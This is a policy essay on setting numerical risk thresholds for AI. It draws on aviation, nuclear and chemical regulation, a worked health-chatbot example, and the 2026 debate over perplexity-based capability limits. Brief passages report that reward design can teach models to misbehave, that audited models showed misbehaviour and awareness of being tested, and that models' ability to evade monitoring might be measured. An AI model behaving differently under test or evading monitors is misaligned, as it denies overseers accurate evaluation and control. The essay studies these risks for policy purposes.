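A body that set a risk threshold for AI would need the legal power to do so, and people would have to accept it as the right body to decide. Companies can limit their own models, but the survey respondents firmly rejected leaving thresholds to companies alone. They also mildly opposed leaving the decision to governments alone, even though governments can pass laws. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. Such a panel would have no power over a developer until a government gave it some.

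Competition makes it harder for companies to act without such a body. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping its own models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment on the grounds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now argues that it would probably be best for third parties to judge safety arguments from all the relevant developers. GovAI's analysis of the change, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

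If a limit applied to every developer, none would need to fear falling behind by obeying it. A body with the mandate and legitimacy to set such a limit could also work around the other three obstacles by choosing a cautious limit while estimates were poor, hearing from people with different values before deciding, and writing separate limits for separate uses. The lack of such a body therefore seems to be the most important of the four explanations.

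However, legal authority does not guarantee a numerical threshold. The EU has such authority over AI models sold in its member states, but its code still lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Weak risk estimates may be part of the reason, since a regulator that cannot tell whether a company has exceeded a limit will struggle to enforce it in court. An accepted authority could announce a figure, but it would do little to protect anyone until people could estimate the risk well enough to compare it with that figure.

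### Whether a number is the right tool

Some people think a numerical limit on risk suits machines whose failures engineers can count, but would do more harm than good for AI. Some participants in the survey and consultation doubted that thresholds of any kind suit AI, because the methods behind them are so weak.

Critics have reasons besides false precision to be wary of numerical limits. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify, as Ziosi and colleagues note, so a numerical limit could draw attention away from them. Companies might also play down risks to stay below a threshold, as survey respondents agreed (1.44). A company that needs a probability below 1 in 10,000 can often find an assumption that produces one.

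Anthropic's policy instead requires a strong argument that a model is safe, without specifying every test in advance. AI is changing so fast that a test chosen today may be useless in a year, while developers can update an argument as new evidence arrives. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two companies could both argue strongly that their risk is "acceptable" when one means a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and the other means 1 in 1,000,000.

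Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating a risk tolerance explicitly. First, a company that does not state one still sets one when it decides that its safeguards are good enough, but outsiders cannot easily examine it. Second, a written tolerance lets people see when standards slip. If the chatbot's developer raised its stated limit from 5 deaths a year to 10, anyone could see the change. If the developer had said only that the risk was "acceptable", the risk could double without any change in the wording.

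The objection about false precision applies to estimates more than to limits. An estimate of 5 deaths a year can be badly wrong, but a limit is a choice and can be stated exactly without knowing anything about the chatbot. False precision becomes a problem when somebody compares an uncertain estimate with the limit as if the estimate were exact. That is a reason to require a safety margin, as the EU code does.

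The objection that some harms are hard to count is stronger. A limit on deaths would not protect a patient from discrimination, and neither would an invented number for discrimination. A rule stated in words, such as a ban on using a patient's race to decide how urgently she needs care, would work better. For deaths, injuries and financial losses, a numerical limit has a clear advantage over the word "acceptable", because people outside the company can argue that the number is too high. The limit does not have to decide every release automatically, and the survey respondents much preferred using thresholds to inform decisions over letting them determine the outcome.

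## How aviation, nuclear power and chemical regulation arrived at their numbers

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and toxic chemicals also had poor estimates and disagreements about values, but they chose numbers. They used data where they had any, but each of their limits includes at least one figure that somebody chose by judgment.

### Aviation

For each hour of flight, the probability that a particular failure in an aircraft's systems will cause a catastrophe should be no more than about one in a billion. A catastrophe here means at least two deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses this figure today, but it comes from British officials' work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives their reasoning:

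1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them were due to the design of aircraft systems. The officials therefore allowed all system failures together one severe accident in 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share.

1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

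Only the first figure comes from accident records. The second was a rough estimate, and the officials assumed the third because adding up the probabilities of every possible failure was too much work. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each exactly at the limit, they would together cause one catastrophe per million hours, which is the rate the calculation started with for all causes combined.

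The figure came from an engineering problem rather than a public dispute. As aircraft systems grew more complex, engineers found it harder to judge by experience what would happen if several parts failed together. The FAA adopted the British figure in *System Design Analysis* (1982) to supplement engineers' judgement. It called its probability ranges goals and treated them as overlapping because probability estimates are inexact. The FAA may still accept a calculated probability of three in a billion as close enough.

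Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: several deaths | About 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each possible failure separately. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type, and each flies for 50,000 hours. Over those 50 million hours, a failure exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of happening. If the aircraft had 100 such possible failures, about five catastrophes would be expected. The FAA writes that its values are not goals for the accident rate, and it doesn't rely on them alone. With rare exceptions, no single failure may cause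 a catastrophe, however improbable. A calculation that meets the limit is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The FAA doesn't use probabilities for some hazards. It requires particular design features for emergency exits, because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that nobody can calculate how likely the exits are to fail when passengers need them. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' errors.

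A limit cannot protect passengers from a hazard that engineers have overlooked. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of the fatal crashes involving MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737. A fault in a single sensor could trigger the software, and the people responsible for its safety had not addressed how likely or dangerous that fault was.

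### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1954 Congress told nuclear regulators to provide "adequate protection" to the public, without defining it. For the next two decades, engineers designed reactors to withstand a set of hypothetical accidents, but nobody calculated the remaining risk. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 provided the first method for calculating it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explain more clearly how safe reactors had to be.

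The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that several groups then proposed different numbers. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, wanted to limit a neighbour's added risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. For accidents with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, suggested a limit of either 100 eventual cancer deaths or 0.1, depending on policy.

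The NRC held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and academics in 1981, published a draft in 1982, adopted a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983, and issued the final policy in 1986. It started from a goal in words, that a nuclear plant should cause individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health". It then turned this into a limit:

added risk of death ≤ 0.1% × risk of death from other causes of the same kind

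In round figures, 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year around 1980, and 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The limits were therefore about

- 5/10,000 × 0.1% = 5 in 10 million a year for sudden death in a reactor accident, averaged over people within a mile of the plant;
- 2/1,000 × 0.1% = 2 in a million a year for death from cancer caused by the plant, averaged over people within ten miles.

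If 1,000 people lived within a mile of a reactor, on average other accidents would kill one of them every two years, and a reactor at the limit would kill one every 2,000 years.

The NRC chose the 0.1% in this calculation, while the death rates come from data. It explained that 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have "no special concern", and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. It also had to choose the distances. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Cutting this to ten miles made the limit harder to meet, because the average included fewer people who lived too far away to receive much radiation.

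The NRC left sabotage out of the calculation because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The 1983 version also had a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the probability of a large-scale core melt and a rule for weighing the cost of safety improvements, but the NRC dropped both from the statement in 1986. The remaining limits mainly influenced the NRC's guidelines for deciding when to make existing plants upgrade. They were not regulations, and the NRC did not intend them to be the sole basis for licensing a plant.

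### Britain's two limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between these two levels, a plant's operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace this approach to a public inquiry into the safety of Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. The inquiry's inspector recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidance on what risks were tolerable, and the HSE did so in 1988. It set an upper limit for workers of a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year, roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. For the public it set the limit at 1 in 10,000, close to the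 average risk of dying on Britain's roads. It considered 1 in a million low enough that people would not usually change their behaviour to avoid it. The HSE later applied the same approach to other industries.

Suppose a plant adds a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death for each of 10,000 neighbours, which is between the two limits. It would cause 0.1 deaths a year on average, so a safeguard that halved the risk would save two lives over 40 years. The operator would have to install the safeguard if it cost £1 million, but could argue that a cost of £5 billion was out of all proportion to the benefit. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the regulator judges each case individually, and that numerical limits matter less than this duty.

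The American and British numbers are close when the two US goals are compared with Britain's broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million, which lies between them. Britain's upper limit is a less suitable comparison. The US figure for sudden death, 5 in 10 million, is 200 times stricter than that limit, but it is a goal, while a British plant above the upper limit is unacceptable in normal circumstances.

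### Chemicals

Congress first tried a limit of zero for chemicals in food. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The standard was hard to apply because chemists kept getting better at finding traces. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay, describes how they went from detecting parts per million to parts per billion. When the FDA used the clause to ban artificial sweeteners after studies on rats, critics called the doses given to the rats unrealistic. Public health advocates replied that better measurement was revealing harms that had always been there.

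For drugs given to farm animals, the FDA turned a requirement of zero residue into a numerical limit on cancer risk. From 1962, the law allowed farmers to give livestock a carcinogenic drug if an approved test found no residue in the meat. If a steak contains 50 parts per billion of the drug, a laboratory that can detect one part per million finds nothing, while one that can detect one part per billion finds the drug, although the steak is equally dangerous in both cases. The FDA therefore had to decide how sensitive the test should be, and so how small a risk it could ignore. It proposed a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million in 1973 and had settled on 1 in a million by 1977.

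In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million in air to one. OSHA reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so it should set the lowest feasible limit. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit because OSHA had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old one.

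The court's main opinion gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, but a 1 in 1,000 chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene might well count. Regulators had to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. OSHA estimated the risk and reimposed its limit of one part per million in 1987.

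In its 1989 rules on benzene as an air pollutant, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set about 1 in 10,000 as the highest lifetime cancer risk it would normally accept for the most exposed person. It also aimed to bring the risk below 1 in a million for as many people as possible. In 1990 it adopted the same range for cleaning up toxic waste sites.

These are risks over a lifetime, while the nuclear limits are risks per year. Spread over 70 years, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1.4 in a million per year. The highest risk the EPA would normally accept is therefore close to the level British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable.

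Regulators still had to estimate the risks, and according to the essay, US agencies got very different results from the same studies. Suppose a high dose of a chemical gives cancer to 10% of rats, and people receive one ten-thousandth of that dose. If risk is proportional to dose, 1 in 100,000 people will get cancer. If doses below some level are harmless, perhaps nobody will. The choice between these assumptions can matter more than the limit.

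After years of lawsuits over such choices, the National Academy of Sciences published a 1983 report, known as the Red Book, that recommended keeping risk assessment, which estimates the harm, distinct from risk management, which decides what to do about it. This was close to Lowrance's distinction, but it did not end the argument over low doses. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. Changing that assumption could lower the estimated risk of an unchanged plant enough to meet an existing limit.

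### What these fields had and AI lacks

Four things could help a regulator choose a number: a system with clear boundaries, a record of the harm it has done, a legal mandate, and a public that accepts the activity.

| | Clear boundaries | Record of harm | Regulator with a mandate | Public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Few severe accidents | Yes | Disputed |
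| Chemicals | Partly: a known substance, but many kinds of exposure | Partly: much of it from animals | Yes | Of the products, less so of the exposure |
| AI in one narrow use | Mostly | Possible to collect | In some fields | Depends on the use |
| General-purpose AI models | No | Very incomplete | In some places, but without a numerical limit | Unsettled |

Engineers need to know where a system will be used because they can't calculate the probability of an accident they haven't thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the designers of an autopilot can describe the aircraft, the weather and the trained crew around it, then look for ways it could cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where other people will use it. The FAA avoids this problem with software by certifying it only as part of a particular aircraft. Regulators could likewise assess a health chatbot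 without assessing everything else its underlying model might do. Their job would still be harder than the FAA's, since the chatbot's users have no training and nobody understands in detail how a learned model produces its answers.

A long record of accidents is helpful but not essential. Nuclear engineers had seen few severe accidents, but they knew how a reactor worked and could estimate how often its pumps and valves would fail. A health service could collect a record for the chatbot by following up patients who had used it. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that risk estimates for the most advanced general-purpose models were still highly unreliable. Leaving out deliberate attacks, as the NRC did with sabotage, would not solve this, because misuse is one of the main risks of these models.

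Chemicals are in some ways the closest precedent for general-purpose AI. Companies put the same substance into many products, and the harm may take years to appear. But according to the essay on chemicals, a substance stays the same, whereas a small change to an AI model can alter how safe it is. Regulators have spent ten years studying some chemicals. If they spent that long on one AI model, its developer would have replaced it long before they finished.

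In all three older fields, a regulator had the authority to set the acceptable level of risk. Behrens and Özcan found the same in their comparison of nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. In AI, companies mainly governed themselves, and even the EU's code still lets them set the acceptable level. Governments have often acted only after a disaster. For example, Congress passed a law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

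Public acceptance is the hardest of the four to judge. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft, and they cite a judgement that the tolerable risk of death from a driverless car is 100 times lower than from a human driver. Acceptance also depends on whether people can choose to avoid the risk. Someone who distrusts a health chatbot can call a nurse instead, but cannot opt out of a cyberattack that a general-purpose model helped someone carry out.

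### Whether the numbers were just conventions

All these numbers are suspiciously round. A sceptic could say that regulators chose them because industry could already meet them, then added a calculation to make them look scientific.

There is some evidence that regulators based these numbers partly on existing practice and judgment. The British officials who worked on Concorde began with aviation's existing accident rate. When NRC staff compared the 1983 goals with some of the agency's past decisions, they found that the goals would generally have led to the same decisions. The FDA's final figure for animal drugs was 100 times looser than its first proposal. According to Behrens and Özcan, France's limit on the probability of reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one, although the physics is the same in both countries.

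The numbers are partly conventions, but they can still protect people. A limit that existing aircraft already meet prevents new aircraft from being less safe. This was the FAA's main aim in 1982, when aircraft were gaining more systems whose failure could be fatal. Regulators can also check a convention against experience. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because decades of service have shown that, together with rules such as the ban on catastrophic single failures, they achieve acceptable safety.

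Regulators did not always choose limits that industry found easy to meet. OSHA cut its benzene limit to a tenth of the previous one, and oil companies fought the change up to the Supreme Court. In Britain, an operator that meets the upper limit must still keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far too much for what they would achieve.

The objection is more serious for general-purpose AI. The officials who worked on Concorde could start from the existing accident rate because millions of people already flew at that level of risk. General-purpose models have no comparable record, so a limit based on what today's models can meet would mostly allow whatever companies had already released. A health chatbot is different. Patients already get advice from nurses and doctors, so a regulator could start from how often nurses and doctors miss an emergency.

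## Choosing a threshold for an AI system

A regulator that holds the health chatbot to the error rate of nurses has chosen to limit missed emergencies instead of deaths, and to base the limit on human performance instead of accident statistics or a survey of patients. For a system that could kill many people at once, the regulator would also have to decide whether 1,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 1,000 separate deaths.

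### What to limit

Governments and developers have set or proposed limits on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, how well it predicts text, and risk itself.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model, is the easiest to measure. The developer can work it out before training begins. Koessler and colleagues consider it a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve more scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic released in December 2026.

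Those figures suggest that the higher threshold misses many models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that this undermines plans for international agreements, which rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters. Another forum user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still be among the exceptions. Anthropic wants lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, but that may not work for long. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years.

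Capability thresholds are closer to harm than compute is, and risk thresholds are closer still but much harder to check. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that companies combine the two:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, the chance of criminals using the model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.
2. Use a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
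3. Make everyday decisions by testing for the capability.

With the chatbot, the same method can turn a limit on deaths into a limit on the under-triage rate. On the developer's best estimates, a chatbot that missed every emergency would cause 250 deaths a year (100,000 × 25% × 1%). So

limit on under-triage rate = acceptable deaths a year ÷ 250

A limit of 5 deaths a year becomes a maximum under-triage rate of 2%, and a limit of 10 becomes 4%. Testers then only have to measure the rate. But the maximum rate depends on the risk model's uncertain estimates. If 5% of the patients who rely on bad advice die, instead of 1%, keeping deaths to 5 a year requires an under-triage rate of 0.4%. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without strictly determining them.

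The largest developers have adopted the third step of this proposal and mostly skipped the first. Outsiders don't know what level of risk a capability threshold should keep the model below, so they can't tell whether the threshold is too lax.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different quantity. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In its standard form,

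loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A token is a word or part of a word. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability is always 1/2, the perplexity is 2. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on a model's ability would be a minimum perplexity.

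Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step. Perplexity has some advantages over ordinary benchmarks. It summarises broad ability in one number, does not reach a maximum score as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning starts.

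Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on this in the company's 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post with the same title, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

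Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures too, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss and very different abilities. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's comparison also includes two others. The capability score combines many benchmarks.

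| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Loss is also easy to game. A developer could change the final phase of training, or train the model partly on a different objective, and get a worse loss without weakening the finished product. The developer would give up almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not buy a model for its loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable,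 but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that stronger pretraining may help. The evidence is weak, because the largest model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

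Larsen and colleagues accept much of this but still favour a perplexity limit if a competent third party enforces it. They think auditors would notice blatant gaming, and they see the limit's failure to cover reinforcement learning as a reason to add other limits. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so capabilities could jump quickly if the limit ended or one company broke it. But they argue that even a temporary limit would provide more time.

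Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems better than relying on loss alone. Pachocki also wanted to use perplexity alongside other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than their exchange might suggest. A sudden drop in loss would be a good reason to test a model more thoroughly. But nobody can convert a loss of 0.876 into a number of deaths, so a perplexity limit would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

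### Risks people already take, and risks they say they would take

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour. He assumed that society had balanced the risks and benefits of older technologies reasonably well through trial and error, so accident statistics would show what risks people accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits in money, and concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. He also estimated that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

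People may put up with a risk without accepting it, though. A worker who breathed asbestos dust in 1950 may not have known the danger or may have had no other job to go to. Regulators using Starr's method could exclude the worst cases by considering only well-known risks that people have had a chance to reduce, such as those of driving, but this would leave few risks to compare with those of a new technology.

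In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered the existing risks too high, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They would accept more risk from activities with larger benefits, and their answers also depended on qualities such as how new or dreadful a risk seemed.

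This approach assumes that people know what risk they would accept, or can work it out when asked. But few people have a settled opinion on whether 1 in a million is a better limit than 1 in 500,000, and survey respondents can ask for a lower risk without giving anything up. Researchers can reduce the problem by explaining the figures, including the cost of extra safety, and giving people time to discuss them. Seventy-six members of one organisation also cannot represent everyone. Such studies are probably more useful for identifying which kinds of risk should have stricter limits than for setting those limits.

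### Weighing costs against benefits

Cost–benefit analysis converts harms and benefits into money and allows an activity if the benefits are larger. To put a price on deaths, economists look at what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies have used values around $10 million or higher.

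The chatbot's estimated 5 deaths a year cost $50 million at $10 million per death. If each of its 10 million conversations is worth $10 to the user, the benefits are $100 million and the chatbot passes. At 113 deaths, the cost is $1.13 billion, more than 11 times the benefits, and the chatbot fails. A fuller analysis would subtract the deaths and benefits of whatever people would use instead.

The calculation assumes that one person's gain can make up for another person's loss. Millions of slightly more convenient evenings outweigh five deaths, even though the people who die get none of the convenience. Defenders reply that refusing to put a value on a life doesn't avoid the trade. A hospital that spends its budget on new beds instead of another ambulance also accepts some deaths in return for other benefits, but without doing the calculation.

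That is a good reply to people who object to putting any price on safety, but not to those who object to an unfair distribution of risk. A regulator can address the second objection by also capping the risk to any individual or group. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities face stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A regulator could likewise set a stricter limit for a chatbot that advises people recovering from heart surgery.

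### No worse than the human it replaces

Another basis is to require an AI system to be at least as safe as the person or system it replaces. It assumes that people already accept the existing risk, and that a replacement with the same or lower risk leaves nobody worse off.

Driverless cars provide the largest set of real data for such a comparison. In September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo reported that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Over 271 million miles without a driver, the cars therefore had about 185 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,026.

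TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that also favoured the cars, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, though the two percentages come from different sets of miles. On average, Waymo's cars easily meet a standard of "no worse than a human driver".

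The averages leave out several things that could matter to a regulator:

- **Deaths.** American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles. A fleet half as deadly would expect one or two, and chance alone could easily hide the difference.
- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nobody inside an empty car can get hurt, so injuries per mile could fall even if the car drove no better than a person.
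- **Particular places.** Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the general result.
- **Shared faults.** One drunk driver does not make every other driver drunk, but one faulty software update could affect every car in a fleet.

Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists, who can be hit by an empty car as easily as by a full one.

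It also matters which human driver the system is compared with. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a bus may not care whether the robotaxi drives better than they do. A regulator can instead compare the system with a careful driver, or with the transport its passengers would otherwise have used.

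A deeper objection is that people may tolerate human error only because they have had no alternative. If a driverless car could cheaply prevent nine-tenths of crashes, matching human drivers would be a poor standard. But a stricter standard can also lead to more deaths. If a regulator banned cars that were half as dangerous as human drivers until they were ten times safer, people would keep relying on human drivers in the meantime. Human performance is therefore a reasonable minimum for a system that replaces a person, as long as the limit becomes stricter when better systems are available. It is much less useful for a model that can do things no human could.

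### Two limits instead of one

Britain's two-limit scheme assumes that some risks are too high for ordinary benefits to justify, and others too low to deserve much effort.

The nuclear limits for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, are a factor of 100 apart. Most difficult cases could fall between them. The outcome then depends on what someone considers a reasonable cost for further safeguards, and a company with good lawyers may be able to argue that every safeguard is too expensive.

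A wide gap between the two limits helps when estimates are poor. The chatbot's estimated 0.2 to 113 deaths a year among 5 million users is an annual risk of between 1 in 25 million and about 1 in 44,000. A single limit of 1 in a million falls within that range, so nobody could tell whether the chatbot met it. With two limits, even the highest estimate is below the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, but the risk might be above the lower limit of 1 in a million, so the developer should adopt cheap safeguards, starting with displaying the emergency number beside every answer. The regulator can decide this without knowing whether the true figure is 5 deaths or 50.

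### Many deaths at once

A limit on expected deaths would treat a technology that kills ten people a year in separate accidents the same as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people at once.

Safety engineers can distinguish them with a frequency–fatality curve, usually called an F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis shows F, how often per year an accident kills at least N people. The curve slopes downwards because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require the whole curve to stay below it:

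F(N) ≤ C ÷ Nᵃ

C sets how strict the limit is overall, and a sets how much stricter it becomes for larger accidents. If a = 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If a = 2, it must be 100 times rarer.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident with at least 50 deaths as intolerable if it was more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. A line through that point with a = 1 has C = 0.01. A Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites used a = 2 and C = 0.001.

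| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency on the British line | Highest frequency on the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year |

Regulators have good reasons to be stricter about large accidents. A disaster can cause harm beyond the deaths themselves if it fills every hospital in a region, destroys a whole community or leaves nobody to look after the survivors. But if a regulator simply gives each death in a disaster more weight, it may spend money on preventing one rare catastrophe when the same money could have saved more people from ordinary accidents.

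Under these lines, a plant can also fail even though it causes fewer expected deaths than one that passes. A plant with a 2 in 10,000 chance each year of killing exactly 100 people, and no other risk, exceeds the British line but causes 0.02 expected deaths a year. Another plant could pass by staying just below the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000, yet cause about 0.075 expected deaths a year, almost four times as many. A regulator that uses an F–N curve should therefore limit expected deaths as well.

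Deaths caused by the chatbot would normally happen one at a time, in different homes. But if a faulty update made it miss every emergency for a week, about 1,900 people would get bad advice. By the developer's best estimates, about 5 of them would die, about as many deaths as the chatbot would normally cause in a year. The regulator's definition of an accident determines whether this counts as one accident with five deaths or five separate accidents. Counting it as one makes more sense, because a single safeguard, such as testing each update on a small group of users first, could have prevented all five deaths.

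### Harm that nobody can undo

F–N curves are even less useful for a disaster that could kill everyone or permanently end human control over AI. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the British line would allow a probability of about 1 in 800 billion a year, and the Dutch line about 1 in 60 sextillion (6 × 10²²). No test or risk model could show that a real system met either figure.

Most of the other bases fail here too. Starr's method depends on society learning from its accidents, which requires survivors who can act differently afterwards. Cost–benefit analysis requires a price for the loss of all future generations, and its result depends almost entirely on that price. There is also no human performance to compare the AI system with.

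Waiting is especially valuable when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 80. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, so a simple calculation favours release. But if a year of research would reveal whether the system was safe, and the delay reduced the benefit from 10 to 9, waiting would have an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Waiting is worth much less if the research would reveal little, or if other companies would release similar systems anyway.

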